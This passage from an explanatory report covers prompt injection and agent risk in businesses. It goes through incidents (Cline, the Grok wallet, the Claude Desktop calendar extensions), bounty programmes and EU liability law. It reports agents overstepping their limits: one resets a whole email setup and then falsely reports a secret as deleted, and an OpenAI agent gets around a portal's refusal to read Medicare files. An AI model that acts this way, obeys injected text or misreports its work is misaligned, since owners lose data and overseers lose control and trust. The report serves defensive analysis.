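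It is hard to know how often this happens. In *Poll*, the programmer Herb Sutter writes that he regularly hears of agents deleting live data or acting after being told not to, but these reports are second-hand. Anthropic's records of harmful actions in Claude Code come closer to giving a rate, but only for sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

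In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave when they deal with several people at once. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could also run commands and rewrite the files that held its notes and instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents, and many of the researchers tried to make something go wrong.

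In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When the researcher kept asking, Ash proposed resetting its entire email set-up, asked for confirmation and went ahead. Its owner had to reinstall the email by hand. Ash also reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

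People routinely ask assistants to delete emails, so this failure can happen without an attacker. The agent asked for approval before acting, but it asked the researcher, who had no authority over the owner's mail. A company that relies on approval prompts has to make sure they go to someone with the authority to approve the action.

Other cases were closer to attacks. Ash gave someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The researchers made up their reasons for asking, but an honest colleague in a hurry might have used much the same words and received the same information.

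Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures could occur, so their 11 main cases don't give a failure rate. They also describe attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge email. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, and few companies would give an office assistant so much freedom. The agents rarely started anything themselves, even when told to work independently, which surprised the researchers. Most of the damage came from agents doing too much for whoever was talking to them.

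### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, although nobody had asked it to break in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal refused its request and the agent found a way around the restriction.

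The portal held aggregate statistics, not individual patients' records. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers.

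Nobody seems to have noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

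The agent was experimental and had reduced safeguards, so the case is limited evidence about the assistants companies buy. But it is strong evidence that an agent can break through an access restriction simply because the restriction keeps it from finding an answer.

### What each remedy can reach

Ordinary access management can deal with most oversharing, because Copilot can't include a file in Dana's answers if she isn't allowed to open it. Administrators can restrict a site to named people, or hide it from Copilot while its owner corrects the permissions. Minasyan describes an automatic weekly check of a company's 100 most active sites. The forgotten salary list is probably on a less active site, so the company has to search those too. Microsoft warns that the problem returns as people create files, join groups and share links, and that some employees will lose access they rely on.

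Similar precautions would have protected PocketOS. A key that worked only in the test environment could not have deleted the live database, and the company could have kept a backup somewhere the key didn't reach. These precautions are harder to apply to chains of agents, because the common permission systems that Tallam reviews check each access separately and don't follow a request from one agent to the next.

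Containment designs can fill some of that gap. If the memo's label stayed with its contents through all three agents, code could stop the summary from reaching the analyst. A sandbox that limited which files Cursor could read might have prevented it from reading the key. But designs that only separate trusted from untrusted text don't help when the agent makes a bad plan from a legitimate request, because no untrusted text has influenced the plan.

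A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach either. The statistics portal is an obvious place to look up medical spending, so an administrator could easily have approved it. Limiting the agent to saved copies of web pages, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does, would have kept it out of the portal but also ruled out any live research.

The rest depends on how the model behaves. If an agent has permission to edit the customer list, code can't reliably tell a sensible deletion from a foolish one. The company can keep earlier versions to undo mistakes, and it can check the records instead of trusting the agent's report that a job is done. Neither measure would stop an agent from taking drastic action in response to a small request, as Ash did.

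Better training is more useful against such accidents than against attacks, because nobody is searching for the one request in a hundred that makes an agent tidy the wrong folder. A company can plan for a low rate of chance accidents. In the Medicare breach, however, the agent behaved like an attacker. After the portal refused its request, it found a weakness and used it. If an agent can keep trying different approaches, a company should expect it to find some of the gaps in its permissions without an outsider's help.

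## Has the harm so far amounted to a disaster?

In 2023 Florian Tramèr predicted that assistants that could browse and act would lead to "pretty much a disaster". Since then criminals have attacked agents in everyday use and stolen money in at least one attack, but the confirmed losses are small. Many of the cases people cite as proof of a disaster are actually flaws that researchers found before any known theft, accidents like the one at PocketOS, or break-ins in which criminals used an AI agent as their own tool.

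### The Cline release

Cline makes a coding assistant. On 21 December 2025 the company began using an AI agent to sort the problem reports posted on its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a report, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a hostile report could give an attacker control of the agent and, through it, the keys Cline used to publish its software.

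Khan warned Cline privately on 1 January 2026, but the company did nothing until he went public on 9 February. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's account of what followed. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key working. On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

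The altered version also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Shapira and colleagues used in their experiment. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as posing no security risk, but that understates the risk, because OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands and nobody had agreed to install it. However, Cline found no other change to the program and says nobody took user data, so the 4,000 downloads shouldn't be counted as thefts.

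The result was mild mainly because of what the attacker chose to do. Until 9 February, the same weakness also exposed the keys for Cline's code-editor extension. Khan writes in *Clinejection* that an attacker could have used them to send malicious software to millions of developers. Ordinary security management failed too. Cline overlooked a warning for more than five weeks, then relied on a management page that didn't list the exposed key. The company has removed the agent and says any future automation of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands.

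### A theft from Grok's wallet

The clearest confirmed theft of money involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Bankr, a service whose agent moves cryptocurrency, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. In May 2026 an attacker used a coded message on X to trick the two agents into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

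BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr, about 80% of the money came back and the rest was in dispute. The lasting loss was therefore at most about $40,000. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account alone controlled it. Few companies would let a chatbot that answers strangers in public control their bank account. The theft proves that attackers can use prompt injection to steal money from a live agent, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a firm with normal payment controls.

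### What attackers are trying

Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to assess the passages, and checked the results by hand. Most of the instructions aimed at AI systems were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, or requests that agents stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and these looked like individual experiments. The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number.

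The scan misses much of the risk to office assistants because the archive doesn't include private email or company files, where Aldgrove's message would be. A search for typical phrases would also miss the sort of email Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote, which made false claims of approval in ordinary business language.

Other researchers have found attackers with clearer plans. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals selling tools that write hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and doubts that every technique would work. It also cites the research group Unit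 42, which found a scam page with text meant to persuade AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page.

Confirmed victims remain rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) counted only a handful in May. Proofpoint says most reports come from research and speculation, not real attacks. Both companies sell email protection and would benefit from reporting more victims, so their modest assessments are fairly believable.

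Proofpoint suspects there are so few victims because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. If so, the low number is little evidence of how good the vendors' defences are, because few criminals have seriously tested them. Google adds that these attacks used to be difficult, and that even a deceived AI system often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. It expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and criminals automate their own work.

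### Cases that inflate the count

Incident databases are a poor source for a total because they mix different kinds of event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), concerns flaws that the company Capsule Security discovered and both vendors patched. The summary names no customer who lost data, although the title suggests that some did.

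News headlines can give the same impression. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a flaw that security researchers found, but anyone counting thefts from headlines would include it.

*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case under investigation in Spain, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The agent in that case was the attacker, whereas the lethal trifecta involves an attacker deceiving the company's own assistant. A company that uses no AI can suffer this kind of break-in, so the case is not evidence against letting an assistant read company mail.

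There is still no confirmed public case of criminals stealing a company's data through an office assistant, though researchers keep finding ways to do it. On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three new ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had already patched all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

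### Willison's missing heist

In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". The magazine's example of actual misuse came from the delivery firm DPD, which switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear at them. At the end of 2025, TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025) covered a flaw found by researchers, an accidental database deletion and a bank's failed chatbot. Three stories are a small sample, but an outlet looking for horror stories would probably have included a big theft if it had known of one.

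Two larger losses have since come up in discussions of AI and theft. In June 2026 a man asked ChatGPT where to exchange some cryptocurrency, and its answer included a link to a fake site. He connected his wallet, approved unlimited spending and lost about $2.1 million by his own estimate, according to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026). The loss is larger than Willison's threshold, but nobody has shown that the thief planted instructions for ChatGPT, and the man authorised the payment himself.

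The case still counts against the view that only agents with the power to act are dangerous. Meta treats a wrong answer as one of the less serious outcomes, but this one contributed to a loss more than ten times as large as the Grok theft.

The other claim involves a much larger loss, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Beam AI, a vendor, lists a $40 million theft from the cryptocurrency firm Step Finance in January 2026 as a loss caused by agents with too much permission. A vendor's list isn't enough to establish that an agent caused the theft, let alone that hostile text deceived one. If the victim or an independent investigator confirmed the claim, Willison's 2025 statement would be out of date.

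Willison also predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. This refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Shuttles had completed 24 missions by then, and NASA had kept launching them despite signs of trouble with the seals that later failed. The comparison suggests that each uneventful month can make people more confident in agents without making the agents any safer.

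None of the confirmed attacks had fulfilled that prediction by early December. The Cline attack came closest, because it involved a deceived coding agent and a release that went to thousands of programmers, but its consequences were too minor. Exame reports that in July about 700 agents linked to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That was far more serious, but Willison's prediction was based on outsiders deceiving coding agents, and these were an AI developer's own agents exceeding their limits. Willison wrote in August that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year".

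### What nobody would notice

The strongest reason to distrust the small numbers is that theft through an authorised assistant can look like ordinary work. If Aldgrove's email makes Dana's assistant open the rival quotations, the access log shows Dana's account opening files that a buyer opens every week.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a similar problem that involved no attacker. An engineer asked a coding assistant for a routine review of some changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file for one access key. The file also held live passwords. The assistant opened it in ten sessions over three weeks and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service, so the passwords were exposed rather than stolen.

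A case in India is better evidence that companies miss such things. On 15 October 2026 the national cyber agency, CERT-In, said AI developers had told it that their agents had got into the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluations. The agents had reached business records, including personal data. *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, in The Indian Express, reports that none of the organisations had noticed. These weren't hijacked office assistants, and an official said the damage was relatively limited. But the victims found out only because the developers reviewed their agents' activity and reported the intrusions, which a thief wouldn't do.

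Fake credentials can reveal thefts that don't show up in ordinary logs. Researchers led by HD Moore at the security company Dragos put fake passwords and keys in nearly two million prompts, sent them to providers that host AI models between July and November, and watched for anyone trying to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that at least three providers had exposed data. Attackers stole a couple of hundred of the fake cloud-service keys and tested some within hours. The weakness was on the providers' side, so this wasn't prompt injection either. But real customers' prompts went through the same systems, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

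Even a company that detects a theft may not have to announce it. European data protection law, for example, requires companies to report certain breaches of personal data, but a stolen list of oak prices contains no personal data.

A large hidden wave of payment fraud is unlikely, because companies usually notice missing money. Data thieves also often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or offering the data for sale. Proofpoint, which monitors criminal forums, describes tools for sale there but not company files stolen through assistants. Spying could go unnoticed for much longer, because a competitor or foreign government that quietly reads a firm's plans would have no reason to reveal itself.

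### Phishing and SQL injection

Email fraud costs far more than any recorded attack on agents. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, or nearly 60 a day. In this type of fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, or take over their account, usually to redirect a payment. Reported losses were $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. The Grok theft was only somewhat larger than that average, before most of the money was returned.

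Companies still use email despite this fraud. They train staff, phone suppliers to confirm new bank details, and accept that some fraud will succeed. Compared with email fraud, prompt injection has so far been a minor problem. But the comparison makes agents look safer than they are, because almost every company uses email, while far fewer use agents widely. Many agents also can't make payments, and some never read text written by strangers.

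The history of SQL injection is less comforting because its worst damage came late. In August 2009, roughly a decade after programmers learned of the problem, US prosecutors charged the hacker Albert Gonzalez over the theft of more than 130 million card numbers in attacks that used SQL injection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of the 2010s. Prompt injection was named only in 2022, so its small losses to date are weak evidence about how much harm it will eventually do.

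SQL injection became rare on websites once programmers adopted parameterised queries. Phishing has no such fix and has remained expensive for decades, which makes it a better guide to the long-term future of prompt injection. Some vendors now describe prompt injection in similar terms. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

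### Disaster or chronic risk

The two descriptions would leave different evidence behind.

| | Ongoing disaster | Chronic manageable risk | The record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Many unrelated companies, repeatedly | A steady but limited share of companies | A handful of confirmed victims |
| Losses | Often ruinous, or harmful to the public | Costly in total, but most victims recover | At most $200,000 in the Grok theft, mostly returned |
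| Effect of repairs | Thefts keep growing despite them | They keep losses from growing faster than the use of agents | Vendors have fixed many flaws before any known theft, but researchers find more |
| Detection | Victims keep discovering large thefts too late | Companies find most incidents early enough to limit them | Poor in the few cases that tested it |

The first three rows fit a chronic manageable risk much better than an ongoing disaster. Detection is a serious exception, because a company can't manage losses it doesn't see. It is fair to call the risk chronic, because the weakness reappears in the same products year after year. It is also reasonable to call it manageable for assistants with limited powers, but companies haven't yet shown that they can manage it for agents that read strangers' text and can also publish software or move money.

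A single attack could overturn this judgement. If someone had used Cline's weakness in January to send password-stealing software to millions of developers, the harm would have amounted to a disaster within days, even if no office assistant had ever leaked private data.

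## Who should carry the risk?

Cline let an AI agent read problem reports from strangers, and the programmers who would have suffered most from an attack through Cline had no say in that decision. Agents often expose people to risks they didn't choose, so somebody has to decide who should prevent the damage and who should pay for it. The AI Now Institute, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OpenAI all assume that attackers will sometimes deceive a model, but their advice ranges from avoiding many agents to using them with tighter controls.

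### Advice from a critic, a government agency and a vendor

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, gives the strictest advice. For its brief *Friendly Fire*, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested a job that vendors often advertise for coding agents, checking someone else's code for security problems. They planted instructions in the code, and the agent ran the attacker's commands on the user's computer. The attack affected Claude Code with three Claude models and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, which dates the brief to 8 July 2026.

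Milanov and Khlaaf argue that nobody can repair this flaw in the model, because today's models can't tell untrusted data from safe instructions. Companies can reduce their exposure by giving agents less freedom, but the two researchers think they will struggle to remove the problem. They therefore advise against using agents at all in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, they advise against any agent that reads untrusted data if at least one of these conditions also holds:

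- It can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach a security-critical environment, which may include the computer it runs on, configuration files, and remote services.
- Its output goes into an automated system that doesn't clean the data it receives.
- People use its output to make decisions about security or safety.

They also discourage using more restricted agents where developers are under time pressure, because hurried people tend to approve whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic's own study supports this, as only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command.

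The conditions, read strictly, rule out most office agents that went on sale in 2026. Dana's assistant probably fails them if it can send mail, because a mail server is a remote service. The version that reads outside mail and answers in plain text would pass, unless she relied on it for decisions such as whether an email is safe.

The demonstration is good evidence against letting an agent run strangers' code on a computer that holds anything valuable, but weaker evidence for the first condition, which applies wherever the code runs. Hostile code in a temporary container with no passwords, private files or network connection has very little to steal. AI Now's advice makes most sense for a power station or an intelligence agency, where a single mistake in the container's settings could be intolerable.

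The NCSC lets each organisation make that judgement. David C wants the people who own the risk to know that it is permanent and that no product they can buy will remove it. He recommends training developers about prompt injection, since even experienced web programmers often misunderstand it. He also wants ordinary code to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but he warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword their instructions. He advises organisations to work out what normal use looks like and log enough to detect departures from it, possibly including the model's full input and output. These steps follow ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard for AI security.

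David C asks whether the organisation can tolerate the remaining risk, rather than listing uses to avoid. His test therefore depends on how much damage an attack would cause, while AI Now's conditions depend mainly on what the agent can do. An agent that can cancel timber orders worth $50 each would probably pass his test but fail AI Now's.

Although OpenAI wants companies to use agents widely, its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives advice close to the NCSC's. It tells customers to "assume context is untrusted" and to make sure that nothing an agent reads can authorise an important action by itself. It also advises them to judge an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do before an independent person or system has to decide again.

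OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to end and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier is approved and the price is below the payment limit, so every check passes. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company needs a rule that covers the task as well as the payment.

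The duties depend on who runs the agent:

| Who runs the agent | What the vendor must do | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, on its own systems | Run the model and handle the data sent to it | Secure the agent's software, its passwords and its access to company systems |
| The vendor | Secure the service, keep customers' data apart and protect any passwords it stores | Decide who may use the agent, what it may reach, and which actions need approval |

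In both cases, OpenAI writes that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". Customers should keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each, and test each agent with hostile instructions hidden in ordinary documents. They should review a connector again whenever it changes, because an update may let a read-only connector write. They also need separate ways to stop an agent and to cancel its access, because stopping a task may leave a working access token behind, and cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way.

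This advice is sound for a bank with a security department, but a furniture maker with one IT manager is unlikely to follow even half of it. The guide also offers little to a customer who had reasonable controls but whose model still followed an attacker's instructions, because it assigns the vendor no duty to prevent this.

### Users who answer for actions they can't check

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* applies the same rule to individual users. It tells them that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled jobs that run while they are away. Dartmouth, an American university that offers the product, repeats this to its own users in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, so responsibility passes from the vendor to the institution and then to the person who made the request.

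Anthropic also tells users that they shouldn't expect to check every command and should instead watch for odd patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. That is realistic, but it means users answer for actions that Anthropic doesn't expect them to check.

Some of the safeguards also have exceptions that an ordinary user could easily miss. The limits on network access don't cover web search or connectors. In the mode that approves actions automatically, Claude screens connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" only if the connector marks them as destructive. The protection against deleting files doesn't apply when Claude controls the screen directly.

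Anthropic's safest advice rules out much of the everyday office work that people buy Cowork to do. Anthropic suggests keeping financial documents away from Claude and not scheduling jobs that send messages. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic had acknowledged a flaw in Claude Code without fixing it, and that the same flaw then appeared in Cowork, where users were told to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information".

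### Safer settings that are off by default

Most people keep the default settings, so a vendor decides much of the risk when it chooses them. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks many of the ways data can get out, but OpenAI leaves it off unless a user or administrator turns it on. Willison saw the mode as a sign that ChatGPT's normal settings won't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, replied that users lose some functions in the mode, and that the tradeoff is worthwhile only for people at higher risk.

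Stuckey's argument is reasonable for someone planning a holiday but less convincing for businesses. OpenAI first presented the mode as meant for a few prominent targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, by June the company was describing it as a setting for people and organisations "that handle sensitive data", which covers nearly every employer.

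Google took a bigger risk with Antigravity, its coding tool, than Microsoft did with Copilot Cowork, which it shipped switched off. PromptArmor found that some of Antigravity's default settings let the agent run commands automatically, according to TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues*.

In *Artificial Insecurity*, the digital rights group Access Now objects to making individuals protect themselves one setting at a time. For example, WhatsApp users who don't want Meta's AI to summarise their shared conversations have to turn on a privacy feature in each chat. The group writes that "shifting the onus onto individuals isn't good enough" and wants governments to demand better security from AI companies, especially when spending public money on their products.

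### A calendar invitation and a tool that runs code

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a user combines tools from different makers. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. Users can add extensions, which run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* explains that one extension can read a calendar while another runs commands. When the researchers asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it", Claude carried out instructions that an attacker had put in a calendar event, even though each extension had done what its maker intended.

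LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 users, and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson said the user must have installed both tools on purpose and allowed them to run without asking permission.

That is a fair point, but a user who agrees to a calendar reader and a command runner hasn't agreed to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation run commands. Neither extension maker could see the combination. Anthropic's application combined the two, so Anthropic was in the best position to add a check whenever text from one tool leads to a command in the other.

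OpenAI's guide tells customers to test capabilities in combination as well as alone. A firm with *n* connectors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to test, so doubling from 10 connectors to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, not counting sets of three or more.

LayerX's Roy Paz wants a "shared responsibility" model like the one in cloud computing, where the provider secures its data centres and the customer secures what it runs there. Security Boulevard's opinion article *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) also calls for one. Its author, whose company finds such flaws, claims that AI vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem wasn't theirs, but the vendors' bug bounties show that the claim is exaggerated. LayerX and the author's company both work in security and gain from alarm about these flaws.

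### What vendors will pay to hear about

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw privately to the company that can fix it. Vendors' exclusions of prompt injection from these programmes are narrower than critics often suggest. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that Google would not pay for prompt injection as such, so making a chatbot talk nonsense earns nothing. Google would pay up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data, such as the victim's email.

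The "known issues" category is more worrying. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google had listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues, so researchers couldn't claim a reward for reporting them, although Google was working on fixes. Companies have a good reason not to pay twice for the same bug, but prompt injection may remain a known issue for as long as language models exist, and researchers who expect no payment have less reason to look for new attacks.

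Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has a similar exception. Microsoft may refuse a reward for flaws in any category for which it is investigating "broad mitigations", and for flaws that depend on how a user configured the product. The programme covers the consumer version of Copilot, tested with personal accounts, so it doesn't show how the company treats reports about the version that businesses buy.

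OpenAI (2026) rewards reports of attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold helps staff confirm that a report is genuine. It also excludes attacks that would be profitable for a criminal, such as an email that works one time in ten and is sent to a thousand companies.

A vendor can pay a researcher for reporting a flaw without telling its customers about it. Aonan Guan showed that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub would reveal secret keys after reading hostile text on GitHub. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, but none published an advisory or added the flaw to the public CVE list. Disclosure matters more for these tools than for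 a service that runs on the vendor's servers, because customers can keep running older versions and their security software looks for known flaws by CVE number.

### Should vendors pay for leaks?

Vendors control much of what can go wrong. They train the model, write the filters, choose the defaults and see attacks on many customers at once. No customer could have fixed the link filter that EchoLeak got past. If vendors had to pay for the damage such faults cause, they would have a stronger reason to find them before attackers do.

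Customers also know too little to judge what they are buying. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about prompt injection and found that the disclosures differ too much for a quick comparison to be reliable. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 is 244 pages long, while Google splits its safety information between a model card and a separate report. A firm can't sensibly agree to carry a risk it can't measure when the seller has already measured it.

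Vendors reply that only the deploying firm knows its data and how much risk it can bear. OpenAI can't tell that the furniture maker's oak forecast is secret and its catalogue isn't, or that renewing a subscription needs a director's signature. Possible losses also vary greatly from firm to firm. A vendor that had to cover them all would either charge careful firms for the losses of careless ones or restrict every firm's agent. And if somebody else paid for every leak, the furniture maker would have less reason to restrict access to the folder with the salary spreadsheet.

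This is a strong argument against making vendors pay for every leak, but they should still be responsible for faults that only they can fix. A sensible rule would charge each loss to whoever controlled the safeguard that failed. Under it, Microsoft would have paid if criminals had used EchoLeak, because its filters failed. If Dana's company lets an agent change suppliers' bank details without a second check, the company should bear any resulting loss, because it knew what was at stake and could have required one.

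The calendar attack falls between the two. Anthropic should carry the loss if its application lets outside text trigger commands by default. If the user deliberately turned off the approval prompts, as Anthropic says the attack required, the user should carry at least part of the loss. This rule would work only if vendors stated plainly what turning off the prompts allows, and separate warnings about each tool don't do that.

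### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already divides some of the responsibility. The furniture maker is normally the "controller" of its employees' data, because it decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that runs the assistant on the company's behalf is normally a "processor". Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Neither has to guarantee that nothing will leak. But after the NCSC's public warning, a company that let an assistant read personnel files and outside mail and send messages, without adding safeguards, would have trouble arguing that its security was appropriate.

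Suppose Aldgrove's email makes Dana's assistant send out the salary spreadsheet. That is a personal data breach under Article 4. The definition also covers lost or altered data, so an agent can cause a breach by corrupting personnel records, even if it leaks nothing. Article 33 requires the furniture maker to notify its data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the employees as well if the risk to them is high.

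Once the vendor becomes aware of a breach, it has to alert the furniture maker without undue delay. The furniture maker could depend on that alert in a case like ShadowLeak, which would have left no trace in its own logs. If the vendor doesn't notice the breach either, the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator never starts. A flaw that researchers report before anyone exploits it isn't a breach, so nobody has to notify the regulator.

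Employees who suffer harm can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The vendor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or acted against the customer's lawful instructions. If one company pays the whole claim, it can recover the other's share. A help page that makes the user responsible for everything doesn't cancel the vendor's duties under this law.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with manipulated models, but mainly in uses it classes as high-risk. These include sorting job applications, but not writing emails or comparing timber prices, so the Act covers David C's example of a candidate who hides instructions in a CV. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its output, including through inputs designed to make the model err. Under Article 26, the company using the system must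 assign competent people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months. A firm that uses a general office assistant to rank applicants may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's heavier duties. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

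Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most powerful general models to test them against attack and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the computers it runs on, but does not determine what a customer's assistant may send by email.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating defaults. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, and any cloud service from the maker that the product needs to work. It probably covers a desktop agent, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to inform affected users.

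The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks and, where applicable, sell products with a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to publish details of the flaws they fix, which would address much of Guan's complaint. It is unclear how regulators will treat prompt injection. A vendor that lists it as a known issue could struggle to argue that its product has no known exploitable vulnerability, but a regulator that took the phrase literally might have to keep every such agent off the market.

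A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone whose agent destroys their family photographs may have a claim against the agent's maker, but PocketOS, as a company, could not have claimed for the loss of its customer database.

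### Standards for agents, and a leak that no rule covers

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance that is generally voluntary for private companies. It has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a summary of the responses it received about agent security. OpenAI's guide cites both among the frameworks and protocols it uses as a starting point, and notes that many of these are still being extended to suit agents. A finished standard could help even without legal force, because buyers could write it into contracts and courts could use it to judge whether a company had been careful.

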